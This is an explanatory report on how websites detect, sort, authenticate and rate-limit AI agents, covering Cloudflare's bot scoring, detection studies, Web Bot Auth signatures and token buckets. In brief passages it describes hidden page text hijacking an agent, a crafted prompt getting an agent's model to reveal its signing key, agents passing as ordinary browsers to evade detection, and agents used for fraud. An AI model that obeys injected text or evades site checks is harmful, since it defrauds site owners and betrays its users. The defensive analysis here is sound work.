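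Cloudflare can therefore help a site block an agent, sell the agent's developer a browser, and provide the system the agent uses to pay for access. Galilee and colleagues, who work there, write that the company "sits in the middle of all of this by design". They regard that position as neutral because the specifications are open, site owners can choose other payment processors and identity providers, and Cloudflare's own products get no privileged route.

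None of these critics presents evidence that Cloudflare favours its own agents. They worry that outsiders would find it hard to tell if it did. Anyone can implement an open signature standard, but the list of trusted signers can still be closed, and that list affects whether a site lets an agent in. Cloudflare could answer much of the criticism by publishing how often it challenges agents that use its own browser, compared with similar agents that don't.

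### Cloudflare's reply

In *Moving past bots vs. humans*, Cloudflare argues that sites already restrict access by blocking shared connections, demanding logins and studying small details of a visitor's browser to guess who it is. If those methods stop working, it expects more sites to require an account for everything, or to leave the open web and sell their content directly to AI companies. By this reasoning, better tools for admitting visitors would leave the web more open than doing nothing.

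Cloudflare says the web can have only two of three properties: decentralised, anonymous and accountable. Today's web is mostly decentralised and anonymous, so a blocked visitor can start again. Logins make visitors accountable but remove their anonymity. Keeping visitors both anonymous and accountable probably requires some body to set and enforce rules. Cloudflare says the open web must be decentralised, and that no single gatekeeper should control who takes part. It hopes that anonymous credentials, which let visitors prove good behaviour without giving a name, will ease the conflict, but admits that it doesn't fully know how to build such a system.

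Cloudflare also says that any new method should let anyone, anywhere in the world, build their own device and browser, use any operating system, and still get access to the web. If approval from particular hardware manufacturers became the only signal that counted, it says, "we should stop". Educated Guesswork raises the same concern, because such a check would let sites shut out software that the user has chosen.

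The test is a good one, and it applies to Cloudflare too. The baker's home-made agent passes as long as a signature is only one of several ways to get in. If many sites began to admit only agents from a verified list with a minimum traffic requirement, her agent would fail through no fault of hers. Cloudflare recommends that most sites allow verified agents. It does not tell them to refuse the rest, but a site owner in a hurry could easily end up doing so.

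Bryan Becker, director of product for Cloudflare's Integrity and Trust products, gives a more practical reason for letting agents in. If sites shut out the ones that follow the rules, he says, "another agent will come along that just doesn't follow the rules", and people will use that one. The incentive is real, since an agent that announces itself is the easiest kind to block. Muse's browser had already reached Loosemore's site looking like ordinary Chrome. Becker's co-presenter, Tiago Sada of Tools for Humanity, says Amazon and JPMorgan Chase are among the companies that have locked agents out.

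Becker is making a prediction, though, and he gives no figures on how many people switch to a less scrupulous agent after a refusal. His company would also gain if websites admitted only agents with credentials. The argument is most convincing for shopping and booking, where the user wants something ordinary and will look for a tool that works. It is no reason to admit the flat fraudster's agent, which would sign its requests only if that helped.

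When the harm comes from a particular action, a service can often avoid this dispute by checking the action instead of the visitor. The classifieds site that asks for proof of the right to let doesn't need to know whether a person, a signed agent or the baker's laptop filled in the form, and it doesn't need any company's list. A small site can't do this when 10,000 anonymous agents are reading it at once. It has to turn some of them away on weak evidence, and it will probably pay a company like Cloudflare to choose which.

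## Whether a service can tell an agent from a person

Such a company sells bot management software, which scores a site's visitors and then challenges or blocks the automated ones the site's owner doesn't want. Many agents don't identify themselves, so the software has to infer what a visitor is from evidence it gathers as the visit goes on.

### From the first connection to a block

When the baker's agent opens the miller's website, the software first checks information that every visitor has to send. The network address suggests whether the request comes from a home or a data centre, and reputation services list addresses with a history of abuse. To open an encrypted connection, the browser then sends a list of the encryption methods it supports. Chrome, Firefox and a simple script send different lists, so the software can reduce each list to a short code, called a fingerprint, and look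 up which programs usually produce it.

A service can also check the details a visitor sends, such as the browser's name and, on a return visit, cookies, the small files a site uses to recognise a browser. The browser's name proves little by itself, but it helps when it conflicts with other evidence, for example when a visitor identifies itself as Chrome but opens its connection the way a script does.

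The site can also count requests and measure the time between them. A script on the page can report the screen size, installed fonts and number of processor cores, and record how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the pointer.

The software combines these signals into a score, say from 0 (surely a person) to 100 (surely a program). The baker's agent might start at 10 because it uses an ordinary browser on a home connection, then rise to 55 when its pointer jumps straight to each button. The miller might admit visitors who score below 40, challenge those between 40 and 80, and block the rest, and he might set stricter limits for his order form than for his price list.

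Cloudflare calls the information sites use to detect bots inherently imprecise, because a site doesn't control the visitor's device. It adds that the same information can be used to track people for advertising.

Even a perfectly accurate score would only measure whether a program is at work, so a fraudster who types every word himself would get a very good one. In *reCAPTCHA and Web Bots Agents* (2025), slides for a standards meeting, an engineer on Google's bot-detection service wrote that anti-abuse systems put much of their effort into finding automation, which leaves agents "guilty by association".

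### What robots.txt can ask for

A site can also state its wishes in its robots.txt file. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a stronger protocol, describes the file's rules as allowing or disallowing named visitors on pages whose addresses start a certain way. The miller could ask GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, to stay out of his recipes while allowing everyone else. In its basic form, the file can't allow a visitor to read a recipe for one customer but disallow copying it to train a model.

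A robots.txt file can't stop anyone, because the server still sends the page to visitors that ignore it. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) found that bots obeyed strict rules less often than mild ones, such as a request to slow down. Crawlers for search-engine marketing complied most, with AI assistants and AI search crawlers close behind. Some bots whose owners publicly promise to respect the file had low compliance.

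Cloudflare has tried to give these requests some force. *Your site, your rules* (Lee and Becker) describes an addition to robots.txt that states whether a visitor may store a page, quote it or reproduce it in full. Cloudflare removes bots that abuse these preferences from its list of verified bots, a penalty that affects only bots already on the list. *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare can now also rewrite a customer's robots.txt to match the customer's blocking settings.

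In September 2026, sites still had no opt-out directive for AI agents as a group, "only a block", according to PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Agents From Ad-Supported Pages*. A block works only on an agent that the site has recognised.

### The cost of false alarms

Suppose a site receives 1,000,000 visits, 2% of them from agents it doesn't want. Its software blocks 95% of those visits and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It therefore blocks 19,000 visits from unwanted agents and 9,800 others, so about a third of the blocked visits were ones the site wanted to serve.

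The result depends heavily on how common unwanted agents are, even if the software stays exactly as good:

| Unwanted agents among 1,000,000 visits | Agents blocked | Other visitors blocked | Share of blocks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 190,000 | 8,000 | 4% |
| 2% | 19,000 | 9,800 | 34% |
| 0.2% | 1,900 | 9,980 | 84% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise 95% detection and 1% false alarms to all three sites. For the site in the middle row to be wrong in only 5% of its blocks, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. The site could give suspicious visitors a puzzle rather than block them. Each mistake would then do less harm, because most people can solve a puzzle and carry on, though some will leave for another shop.

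Few owners know which row describes their site, and the published traffic figures don't show them. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, writing for Cloudflare in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, say that more than half of internet traffic became non-human for the first time in 2026. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, had not expected this until late 2027, according to The Decoder's *Cloudflare replaces its blanket AI bot block with granular controls*. However, *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) cites an industry report that already put bots at 51% of web traffic in 2024.

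These totals all include search engines, monitoring tools and other programs unrelated to AI, although Weiss and colleagues call the whole non-human share "agent traffic". According to a narrower Cloudflare figure, which Wang and colleagues also cite, AI bots made 8.7% of requests for web pages in 2025. Those bots include crawlers that collect training data.

Agents that fetch pages for a user probably make up a small but fast-growing share of automated traffic. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how shops deal with agents, cites network data in which crawling triggered by a user's action grew more than fifteenfold during 2025. Among the crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare can identify, Weiss and colleagues attribute 52% of requests in June 2026 to training and more than 36% to crawlers that mix purposes. If those groups don't overlap, less than 12% remains for everything else, including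 agents. The breakdown doesn't include agents that pass for ordinary browsers.

### Three laboratory tests

Researchers have reported better results than 95%, though on test sites with few kinds of visitor. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, set up websites with different defences and sent them simple scrapers, browser automation tools and six AI agents. They also visited the sites themselves. From 1,383 recorded visits, they trained a classifier to identify the tool behind each one, leaving out the simplest scrapers. The classifier was right 59.6% of the time using only the network address, 45.4% using only the encryption fingerprint, 80.6% using both, 93.1% using only browser details, and 99.3% using all the evidence.

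The low figures understate what a site could do, because mistaking one agent for another counts as an error even if the site would treat both alike. The 99.3% overstates it, because all the human visits came from two Linux machines running Chrome or Firefox. The study therefore can't show how often the classifier would mistake a person using an old phone or an unusual browser for an agent.

Wang and colleagues recruited a more varied group. They had 56 students book a flight, shop and post on a forum using their own computers, and ran seven agents through the same tasks 1,000 times each. They scored their classifier by F1, which combines the share of its labels that are right with the share of cases it finds, and equals 1 when it makes no mistakes. The classifier scored 0.82 using browser details alone, 0.9994 using behaviour alone, and 1 using both.

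Behaviour worked so well because the agents used a page very differently from the students. Students moved the pointer across the screen, while an agent's pointer appeared at the button it was about to click. Students also typed more slowly and less evenly than the agents, several of which pasted or filled in whole fields at once.

A perfect score on a small sample does not show that the false-alarm rate is zero. The researchers held back a fifth of the data for testing, including roughly 109 of the 546 human sessions. Zero false alarms in 109 sessions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.7%. At that rate, the site with 1,000,000 visits would turn away more than 26,000 wanted visitors to catch 19,000 agents. The uncertainty is wider still because each student contributed several sessions.

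The classifier also did worse on tasks it hadn't seen. When the researchers trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, the lowest score was 0.63 using behaviour alone and 0.93 with browser details added. A shop can collect examples from its own checkout page, but a company that protects millions of sites has to handle layouts its software wasn't trained on.

Detection also takes time. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) identified six agent types, human visitors and traditional crawlers with 100% accuracy in a controlled test, but their F1 score after only three requests was just over 0.6. In the study by Wang and colleagues, accuracy levelled off after about a minute when the classifier used both kinds of evidence. A shop can wait that long because the purchase comes at the end of the visit, but by then an agent on a newspaper's site already has the article.

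Commercial defences did much worse. When Wang and colleagues turned on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots, only one of the seven agents, Manus, failed to complete the tasks. Manus is on Cloudflare's list of verified bots, so the researchers think Cloudflare probably recognised it because it identifies itself. Some agents in the study by Fayolle and colleagues got past every defence on the test sites.

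### The user's own browser

The agents that were easiest to recognise ran in data centres. ChatGPT's agent, for example, always reported the same unusual screen size and had an encryption fingerprint that no other tool in the study by Fayolle and colleagues shared. An agent on its user's own machine has none of these peculiarities. It uses the user's home IP address, and its encryption fingerprint often matches that of a browser a person would use. If it works inside the user's browser, it may also inherit their cookies and logins.

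Suppose the baker lets an agent work in the Chrome window where she is already signed in to the miller's shop. The miller's software detects the same laptop, connection and account as before, so nothing about the device can show that an agent is using it. Wang and colleagues found that three agents tested on the same Mac produced identical browser fingerprints. They found no overlap between the agents' fingerprints and people's, but warn that this may only be because the students in the study brought their own computers.

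The remaining signal is behaviour, which is ambiguous when a person and an agent share a session. The baker might choose the flour herself, let the agent fill in the delivery address and then click the order button. A single score for the whole visit would average her behaviour with the agent's. People can also behave like agents. Someone who can't use a mouse may navigate by keyboard and produce no pointer movement, and someone who keeps an address in a notes file will paste it. Cloudflare includes screen reader users among the visitors whose browsing no longer fits the old patterns. A study of undergraduates gives little evidence of how often a behavioural test would lock such people out.

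The difficulty matters less where a service can cap what an account does, and most on pages that anyone can read without logging in.

### Whose crawler was it?

In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of crawling such pages in disguise. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken an outside browser service's requests for Perplexity's.

By Perplexity's figures, Cloudflare overstated that part of the traffic by a factor of at least 66. Outsiders can't check this because the logs belong to the companies involved. Academic papers have nonetheless repeated Cloudflare's account. *terms.txt* says Cloudflare "documented" the practice, and Kang and colleagues write that it "observed" Perplexity bypassing robots.txt.

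In Cloudflare's direct test, ChatGPT stopped at the robots.txt file and Perplexity did not. This is stronger evidence than the traffic totals because Cloudflare set up the test and knew which assistants it was testing, while the totals depend on tracing millions of unlabelled requests to one company. Cloudflare and Perplexity could both be partly right if Perplexity did fetch forbidden pages and Cloudflare also counted other companies' visits against it.

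Perplexity also argued that fetching a page for one person differs from crawling, and even perfect attribution wouldn't have settled that question. Cloudflare has since accepted a version of the distinction, though it uses it in a way Perplexity may not like.

### Search, Agent and Training

On 1 July 2026 Cloudflare replaced its single switch against AI bots with three settings, available on every plan. As Lee and Becker define them, Search covers bots that index a site to answer questions about it later, Training covers crawlers that take content to build or adjust a model, and Agent covers automated visits that act for a person, usually in real time. Agent includes both a chatbot that fetches one page and a model that drives a browser. For each category, a site owner can block bots everywhere, only on pages that show advertisements, or nowhere.

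On 15 September, a new Cloudflare default took effect that allows Search bots but blocks Training and Agent bots on pages with advertisements. Sources differ on what it covers. Lee and Becker mention only new domains, as does Cloudflare's documentation page *Block AI Bots*, which adds that all customers could opt out beforehand. Engadget's *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies* reports that the default covers new customers, new sites belonging to existing customers, and free accounts that had not opted out by the deadline. FutureCIO (2026) also includes existing free customers who left their settings alone, as does Lacsina's *Millions of websites could start blocking AI bots today*, published on 15 September.

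Including free accounts makes the change much larger, because small sites seldom alter a default. None of these reports lists paying customers' existing sites among those covered, so their owners would have to choose the block themselves. Under a related change from the same date, any customer who blocks Training, paying or not, also blocks crawlers that combine training with search. Lee and Becker name Googlebot as one.

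The Agent setting can act only on agents that Cloudflare recognises. Cloudflare says the setting blocks verified bots in that category and some unverified ones. Wang and colleagues published their test before the new settings appeared, so their result doesn't measure this one, but the difficulty they describe remains. On a recipe site with advertisements, the default should stop a hosted agent that signs its requests, but may well admit the baker's agent, which looks like Chrome on a home connection.

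That is hard to reconcile with the warning about driving people towards agents that break the rules, which came from Becker, a co-writer of the July post. The post argues that honesty earns a bot more access. Until July, Cloudflare allowed verified bots by default. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare changes AI crawler access rules* explains that verification now confirms only who a bot is, while its category and the site owner's settings determine whether it gets in. Under the default settings, an agent gains nothing by declaring itself on a page with advertisements.

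### Lost revenue or harm?

Lee and Becker write that the default rule protects human attention, because an advertisement is a sign that the owner meant a person to see the page. Weiss and colleagues describe the loss behind the rule, a fall in human traffic of as much as 40% in less than a year in some of the most heavily crawled categories. They blame AI systems that answer questions without sending readers to the source. Agents are only part of the cause, since many of the answers come from an index or a trained model and involve no new visit.

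Publishers have good reason to refuse visitors who cost money to serve and never see an advertisement. But the default depends on whether a page carries advertisements, which has little to do with whether an agent is dangerous. It doesn't affect a bank's login page, which usually has no advertisements, but it does block an agent looking up a bread recipe on a page that has them. If the classifieds site in the flat fraud showed advertisements, the default might block the fraudster's agent, but it would also block an honest landlord's.

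Cloudflare's other new product, Pay Per Use, fits the same interpretation. According to Engadget, it pays site owners when their content appears in a chatbot's answers. That can compensate a site owner for lost readers, but it wouldn't help the six tenants who paid a deposit on a flat they couldn't have.

Cloudflare does have categories that relate more closely to harm. Its new database of known bots sorts them into eleven classes, including "Transact", for checkout actions on a user's behalf, and "Security Testing", for programs that look for weaknesses in a site. Lee and Becker say large customers can already look up these classes and will get a control panel for them later in 2026. A shop could then let agents browse its catalogue but block them from checking out, provided the agents have told Cloudflare what they are.

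## What a signed request proves about an agent

A shop that lets agents browse its catalogue but not check out has to trust the names those agents give. Agents usually give their names in the User-Agent header, a line in each request that the sender can fill in with anything. When Cloudflare proposed signed requests in May 2025, it described the faults of two other methods. An operator can publish the network addresses its bots use, but several companies may share an address, and addresses change over time. An operator can also share a secret with each website, but this becomes impractical once its bots visit thousands of sites.

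A public-key signature uses two keys, a private one that the signer keeps and a public one that anyone may have. Only the private key can produce a valid signature on a text, and anyone with the public key can check the signature.

### Signing one request

Suppose a company at agents.example runs a hosted agent, and a customer asks the agent to compare flour prices. Before the agent can sign anything that Cloudflare will accept, the company has to set up its keys. Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth*, a guide for operators, describes the steps:

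1. Generate a key pair.
2. Publish the public key in a key directory, a small file at a fixed address on the company's own website.
3. Sign the directory too, with each key in it, so that nobody can copy the file to another site and register it in the company's name.
4. Submit the directory's address to Cloudflare for review.

After that, the platform that runs the agent's browser adds three headers to each request. A request to the miller's site might look like this, with the key and signature shortened:

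```
GET /flour/prices HTTP/1.1
Host: miller.example
Signature-Agent: "https://agents.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent");
  created=1793880000;expires=1793880060;
  keyid="poqk...38r0U";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:jdq0...erp3LWBA==:
```

`Signature-Agent` gives the location of the key directory. `Signature-Input` begins with the signed parts in brackets. `@authority` stands for the domain receiving the request, here miller.example, and `signature-agent` is the header above it. The two times, in seconds since 1970, make the signature valid from 12:00:00 to 12:01:00 UTC on 5 November 2026. The key ID is a short code calculated from the public key, and the tag marks the signature as meant for bot authentication. `Signature` holds the resulting signature.

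The platform signs a short text that it assembles from those pieces:

```
"@authority": miller.example
"signature-agent": "https://agents.example"
"@signature-params": ("@authority" "signature-agent");created=...
```

The last line repeats everything in `Signature-Input`, including the times and the tag, so nobody can extend the deadline without invalidating the signature.

If the miller uses Cloudflare, its software checks the request before his server receives it. Cloudflare's *Message Signatures are now part of our Verified Bots Program* (2025) gives the order:

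1. Look for the three headers.
2. Compare the key ID with the keys Cloudflare already knows.
3. Check that the expiry time has not passed.
4. Check the tag.
5. Rebuild the signed text from the request that actually arrived.
6. Use the public key to test whether the signature matches that text.

Because of the second check, even a valid signature fails on Cloudflare if its key is unregistered. A site that checks signatures itself could accept other keys. When any check fails, Cloudflare falls back on its ordinary bot detection, as it would for a visitor with no signature.

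### Copying and replaying the request

Suppose a dishonest employee of the miller copies the three headers from the server's logs and sends them to a bank at bank.example, hoping to pass as the agent. The bank's software rebuilds the first line of the text as `"@authority": bank.example`. The platform signed a line that read miller.example, so the signature doesn't match. The platform signs the domain because otherwise any site the agent visited could impersonate the agent everywhere else.

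If the employee sends the same headers back to the miller's site at 12:05, the expiry check rejects them. Changing the expiry time to 12:10 gets them past that check but also changes the signed text, so the signature fails at the last step.

Between 12:00 and 12:01, though, a copy sent to the miller's site would pass. A signer can include a nonce, a random value for one-time use, and a site that remembered past nonces would recognise the copy. Cloudflare recommends including a nonce but doesn't check it, and relies on short validity windows. In its guide, it says a minute is often enough, but the sample request there is valid for an hour, and the samples in its 2025 posts are valid for just over three hours. An operator who copies one of these samples gets much weaker protection than a one-minute window would give.

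The sample above also leaves the page address unsigned, so during that minute a thief could attach the headers to a request for a different page on the miller's site. An agent's operator can sign more of the request, but Cloudflare's minimum recommendation is the domain alone. When OpenAI began signing requests from its Operator agent, one of its engineers said sites could now verify that nobody had tampered with the requests, but this is true only of the parts OpenAI signs. The practical risk is small because an encrypted connection hides the headers from eavesdroppers, so a thief would need access to the machine at one end.

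### What the miller learns

If every check passes, the miller knows that the holder of the private key for agents.example signed a request to his site for that minute. Cloudflare's records connect the key to whoever registered it. The signature prevents a scraper from posing as the agent, and the records give the miller somebody to complain to. Hugging Face had nobody to complain to when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026, although a signature would have helped only if the attack had gone through software that signed its requests.

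The miller doesn't learn which customer sent the agent or what the customer allowed it to do. The signature also gives him no information about intent, although Browserbase, which rents out remote browsers for agents, has claimed that Web Bot Auth will let it "assert the good intentions of our customer's agents in a cryptographically secure way". If the fraudster advertising a flat he doesn't own used a remote browser that signs its requests, the signatures would be as valid as an honest landlord's. Signatures would also stay valid if hidden text on a web page took over an honest customer's agent, because the platform would keep signing its requests.

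The Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group that works on identity standards, warns that a cleverly written prompt could get an agent's model to reveal its private key. If the browser platform keeps the key and signs requests, the model never needs to have the key. The group also points out that knowing an agent's identifier may help someone stop that agent but doesn't protect them from a malicious person who starts another one.

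### Verified bots and signed agents

Before Cloudflare accepted signatures, applicants to its list of verified bots proved their identity with address ranges or domain records, some of which Cloudflare checked by hand. From 1 July 2025 it also accepted signatures, and it promised to review signed applications faster. Its bot management software didn't challenge verified bots because, Cloudflare reasoned, they had already identified themselves as bots.

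That suited a search crawler, which does one job for one company. It suited a hosted agent less well, because the company running the browser doesn't choose the task. In August 2025 Cloudflare therefore added signed agents, a category with three conditions:

- an end user generally directs the agent;
- the platform it runs on signs its requests, and Cloudflare validates the signatures;
- the agent complies with Cloudflare's policy for the category.

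Cloudflare classifies its Browser Rendering service, which many customers use for their own purposes, as a signed agent. Its URL Scanner runs on Browser Rendering but does a single job for Cloudflare, so it counts as a verified bot and has a separate signature. A site can tell the scanner from other traffic on the same service, but it can't use the shared signature to tell the other customers apart.

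Cloudflare is experimenting with a header that would identify an agent's operator when its requests pass through another company's platform. If OpenAI's traffic reached a site this way, the request could carry `Forwarded: for="openai"`. A site owner's decision to allow OpenAI would then apply through any intermediary that Cloudflare trusts. The header would not identify the person using the agent.

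Signing also identifies the visitor as a bot. Browser Rendering always receives a bot score of 1, which on Cloudflare's scale means certainly automated. In 2025 this did not hurt verified bots, because they were exempt from challenges. Since the July 2026 change, verification alone no longer gets a bot in, and under the new default a valid signature can get an agent blocked on pages with advertisements.

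### The standard's status

Web Bot Auth applies the HTTP Message Signatures standard to bots. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's core technical standards, has published that standard as RFC 9421, but Web Bot Auth is still a proposal.

The charter for the IETF's Web Bot Auth working group was approved on 23 October 2025, according to the group's official history, *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*. A charter lets a group start work but doesn't adopt a particular text. An early *DRAFT Charter* listed two documents, both with the name Meunier in their titles, that the group "might consider for adoption". Cloudflare's guide, last updated on 27 August 2026, still cites both under that name. By IETF convention, a draft that a group adopts gets a new name beginning "draft-ietf". Cloudflare is therefore running a proposal by individuals, even if the group has since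 taken up a later version. Claims that the IETF has adopted Web Bot Auth may confuse forming the group with adopting the draft.

The IETF's WebBotAuth group seems to be making slow progress. The IETF's *WebBotAuth Charter*, a set of slides from the group's early work, reports that the first meeting showed "we do not have a clear view on the scope of the work". The group decided to write down its requirements before designing an architecture. Its specifications of the authentication method were due by 30 April 2026, but the IETF's *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (2026), an individual's draft dated that month, still described its purpose as informing discussion of the group's scope.

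Later drafts write the `Signature-Agent` header in a different form, and Cloudflare rejects signatures that use it, so an operator who followed the newest version would fail Cloudflare's check. The early draft charter warned against creating new "choke points" around the identity of bots, and Agent Community made much the same complaint about Cloudflare's list.

### How many agents sign?

Adoption of request signing is hard to measure. Cloudflare's directory of known bots and agents has more than 800 entries, but we can't tell from this how many sign their requests. The directory includes search crawlers and other bots that aren't agents, and Cloudflare can verify a bot by other means, such as domain records. The total also gives a crawler that makes a billion visits the same weight as one that makes a thousand.

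Signing varies between agents. The first signed agents, in August 2025, were ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. OpenAI's dots sign only from the cloud, and the browser in Meta's Muse didn't sign its requests on Loosemore's site. OpenAI and Meta both have the money and engineers to sign every request, so cost can't be the reason they don't.

Agents may have more reason to sign their requests when they shop. Visa and Mastercard have protocols in which merchants rely on companies such as Cloudflare to verify agents' signatures, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare partners with Visa and Mastercard to secure AI agent shopping*.

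### Trusted Agent Delegation

Even if every hosted agent signed its requests, sites would still face the problem in Cloudflare's Ezra example, where a bank can't ban the assistant for one client's password guessing without locking out its other three clients. A shop has a similar problem with a disputed purchase, because it can't prove which client authorised it.

The Trusted Agent Delegation framework starts from the idea that using an intermediary shouldn't change what a customer and a site owe each other. Rijo reports that Cloudflare calls this the Intermediation Principle. It wants sites to be able to recognise, serve and hold accountable a customer who sends an agent, much as they could if the customer visited directly. The framework defines four levels of identification, and a site can require a higher level for riskier actions. Biometric Update describes the levels, and applying them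 to Ezra shows how they differ:

| Level | What the bank can recognise | What it can do about the client guessing passwords |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Only Ezra | Ban Ezra, and with her all four clients |
| Session | One errand | End that errand, though the client can send Ezra again |
| Account | The same client on every errand | Ban that client and keep serving the other three |
| Unique | The same person everywhere | Ban the client even if he hires another assistant |

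At the account level, the identifier can come from the operator or from a third party. If the operator supplies it, the bank has to trust the operator not to give a banned client a new one. At the unique level, a third party supplies it, for example through a government ID or a "proof-of-human" credential. Tools for Humanity provides one such credential, World ID, so it stands to gain if sites require the highest level. The company claims more than 40 million World ID users, nearly 20 million of them verified in person. An identifier that works everywhere would let companies connect a customer's activity across services.

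Cloudflare's hashed user ID already works similarly to the account level. It is part of an early-access tool that flags logins and sign-ups made by a personal agent, so the tool should help a shop with customer accounts more than a newspaper with open pages.

The framework's last part is the operator's duty to act on reports of abusive users. Public opinion seems to favour this. Biometric Update cites a survey by SEON, a fraud prevention company, in which 65% of respondents said they would hold the company behind an agent responsible for fraud. But every user an operator bans is a lost customer, and the framework's proponents acknowledge that people may prefer an agent with no limits to a restrictive one. Cloudflare's plan to make verified status depend on these controls gives operators a reason to enforce them, though a weak one wherever that status brings few benefits.

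### A key on the baker's laptop

Cloudflare's proposal covers only agents hosted somewhere other than the user's device. It defines personal agents as automations that control "a cloud computer or browser". Rijo reports that the proposal treats local agents such as OpenClaw separately, together with agents in a user's own browser. The baker's agent therefore falls outside the framework.

Her agent is technically able to sign its requests. Cloudflare's 2025 demonstration used a Chrome extension that signed each outgoing request. Her difficulty is finding someone the miller would trust to vouch for the key.

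She could vouch for it herself by publishing a key directory on her bakery's website. The miller could then recognize Thursday's visitor as the same agent that came on Monday, and come to trust it over time. However, a fraudster can do the same with a new domain every week. She couldn't get onto Cloudflare's list if Cloudflare applies the traffic threshold that Agent Community describes.

The developer of an agent program could vouch for it. If every copy came with the same key, anyone could extract it, and one abuser would ruin the key's reputation for everyone. If each copy had its own key, the developer would need to know its users well enough to cancel the right key, and an open-source project may have no user accounts. Block designed its agent Goose to run locally, but Cloudflare still included it in the first group of signed agents, explaining that customers use these agents' remote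 browsers. That doesn't explain who would hold the key for a copy of Goose running entirely on a user's own computer.

The maker of the computer could vouch that it is running a particular, unmodified program. 1Password, which makes a password manager, writes that cloud platforms can offer such proof but a typical consumer laptop doesn't by default. Secrets are also less safe on a laptop, because other programs running under the same user can read an agent's keys from memory, so malicious software on the baker's laptop could sign as her agent. Even with better hardware, the proof would show which program is running but not what it is being used for. Requiring it would also exclude people who write their own agents, and Cloudflare has said it doesn't want to exclude them.

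I think the best candidate is a service where the baker already has an account. She could log in to the miller's shop herself and approve her agent's key, with permission to order flour but not to change the delivery address. The miller wouldn't need a list of trusted operators, because he would be relying on his own customer's approval.

Parts of this already exist for hosted agents. In October 2026, Meta and the AI company Sierra published a draft of the Personal Agent Protocol. According to Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026), the protocol lets a business check an agent's identity and then issue a session that works only with that agent's key. Descope's Envoy adds limits on what the agent may do and asks the customer to approve sensitive actions on their phone. It also records the customer and the agent separately, and agents don't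 have to register beforehand. I see no reason in principle why the key couldn't be on a laptop, though 1Password's warning about theft would still apply.

An agent can avoid all this by logging in with the baker's password and one-time code. Help Net Security notes that this looks like an ordinary human login to the site, and nothing in the session records that an agent was involved. The miller could make the approved route more attractive, but he can't remove the other one while his customers still have passwords.

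### Why unsigned visitors matter

An agent's operator will compare how a site treats signed and unsigned visitors. Suppose a shop admits every signed agent, and its software catches 30% of the unsigned ones. Signing raises an honest operator's chance of entry from 70% to 100%. A fraudster who expects the shop to ban his key will leave his agent unsigned and still get in 70% of the time. On a page where the shop blocks all declared agents, signing cuts the honest operator's chance of entry from 70% to zero.

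The shop could treat unsigned visitors more harshly, but nearly all people are unsigned visitors too, since ordinary browsers don't use Web Bot Auth. Suppose that on the site with 1,000,000 visits, the 2% from unwanted agents are all unsigned and the rest come from people. If the site gives everyone a puzzle and one person in fifty gives up, it loses 19,600 visits from people and hinders 20,000 visits from agents, some of which will solve the puzzle. Anonymous tokens of the kind described in Search Engine Journal's *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative* might eventually let people show that a human is involved without giving a name, but the article reports no launch date.

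Until then, a site can limit its checks to the steps where an unknown visitor could do damage. The miller can let anyone read his price list, and require an approved key or the baker's confirmation on her phone only for orders over $500. An agent gains little by concealing what it is on his public pages, and he doesn't have to test everyone who wants to know the price of rye.

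## How far rate limits bound the damage

A rate limit caps the number of actions, unlike the miller's $500 threshold, which depends on the size of an order. Rate limits apply even to agents that detection software misses. The harm that still gets through depends on how high the cap is, how soon somebody closes the account, and how many accounts the agent has.

### The token bucket

A common form of rate limit is the token bucket. Each account has a bucket that holds at most *b* tokens and refills at *r* tokens an hour. Every action uses one token, and the service refuses any action that arrives when the bucket is empty. With a bucket of 20 that refills at 10 an hour, someone can send 20 emails at once and then one every six minutes.

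Suppose an agent starts with a full bucket and acts as fast as it can until the service cuts it off at time *T*. The most it can do is

*b* + *rT*

If *b* is 20, *r* is 10 an hour and *T* is 6 hours, the agent can take 20 + 60 = 80 actions on one account. A fraudster running the agent on 50 accounts can take 50 × 80 = 4,000 actions. The table shows how the total falls when the service changes one thing at a time.

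| Change | Actions per account | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 4,000 from 50 accounts |
| Cut off after 1 hour instead of 6 | 30 | 1,500 from 50 accounts |
| Refill 5 tokens an hour instead of 10 | 50 | 2,500 from 50 accounts |
| Hold 5 tokens instead of 20 | 65 | 3,250 from 50 accounts |
| Raise the cost of an account from $2 to $10, for a fraudster with $100 | 80 | 800 from 10 accounts |

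Responding faster can't prevent all the damage, because an agent can use its first 20 tokens within seconds. With 50 accounts, that allows 1,000 actions before any member of staff could react. The average delay also doesn't show how unevenly the actions are spread across accounts. If the service closes 49 of the accounts after one hour but misses the last one for 30 days, the 49 take 1,470 actions in total and the last one takes 7,220.

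A lower refill rate also slows down honest customers. If the baker wants to email 60 regulars about Christmas orders, she needs four hours at a refill rate of 10 an hour and eight hours at 5 an hour.

Raising the price of accounts helps partly by making some abuse unprofitable. An attacker profits from an account only if the value of one action, multiplied by *b* + *rT*, exceeds the account's price. The spammer who paid $2 an account and earned one cent a message needed to send more than 200 messages from each account to profit. Under this bucket he reaches 200 after 18 hours, so he loses money if the provider closes his accounts before then.

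The formula is most reliable for accidents. If the baker's agent gets stuck in a loop and emails the miller all night, it does so from her one account, so the cap holds however badly the agent behaves. A fraudster, though, can get around the cap by opening more accounts.

The reasoning so far treats all actions as about equally harmful, which is wrong for cases like the leaked medical file. Services can adjust for size by making bigger actions use more tokens, so that an email to 300 people uses 300. This doesn't help with small actions that do serious harm, such as deleting the only copy of a database. The service has to hold those requests until someone approves them.

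### Limits that services publish

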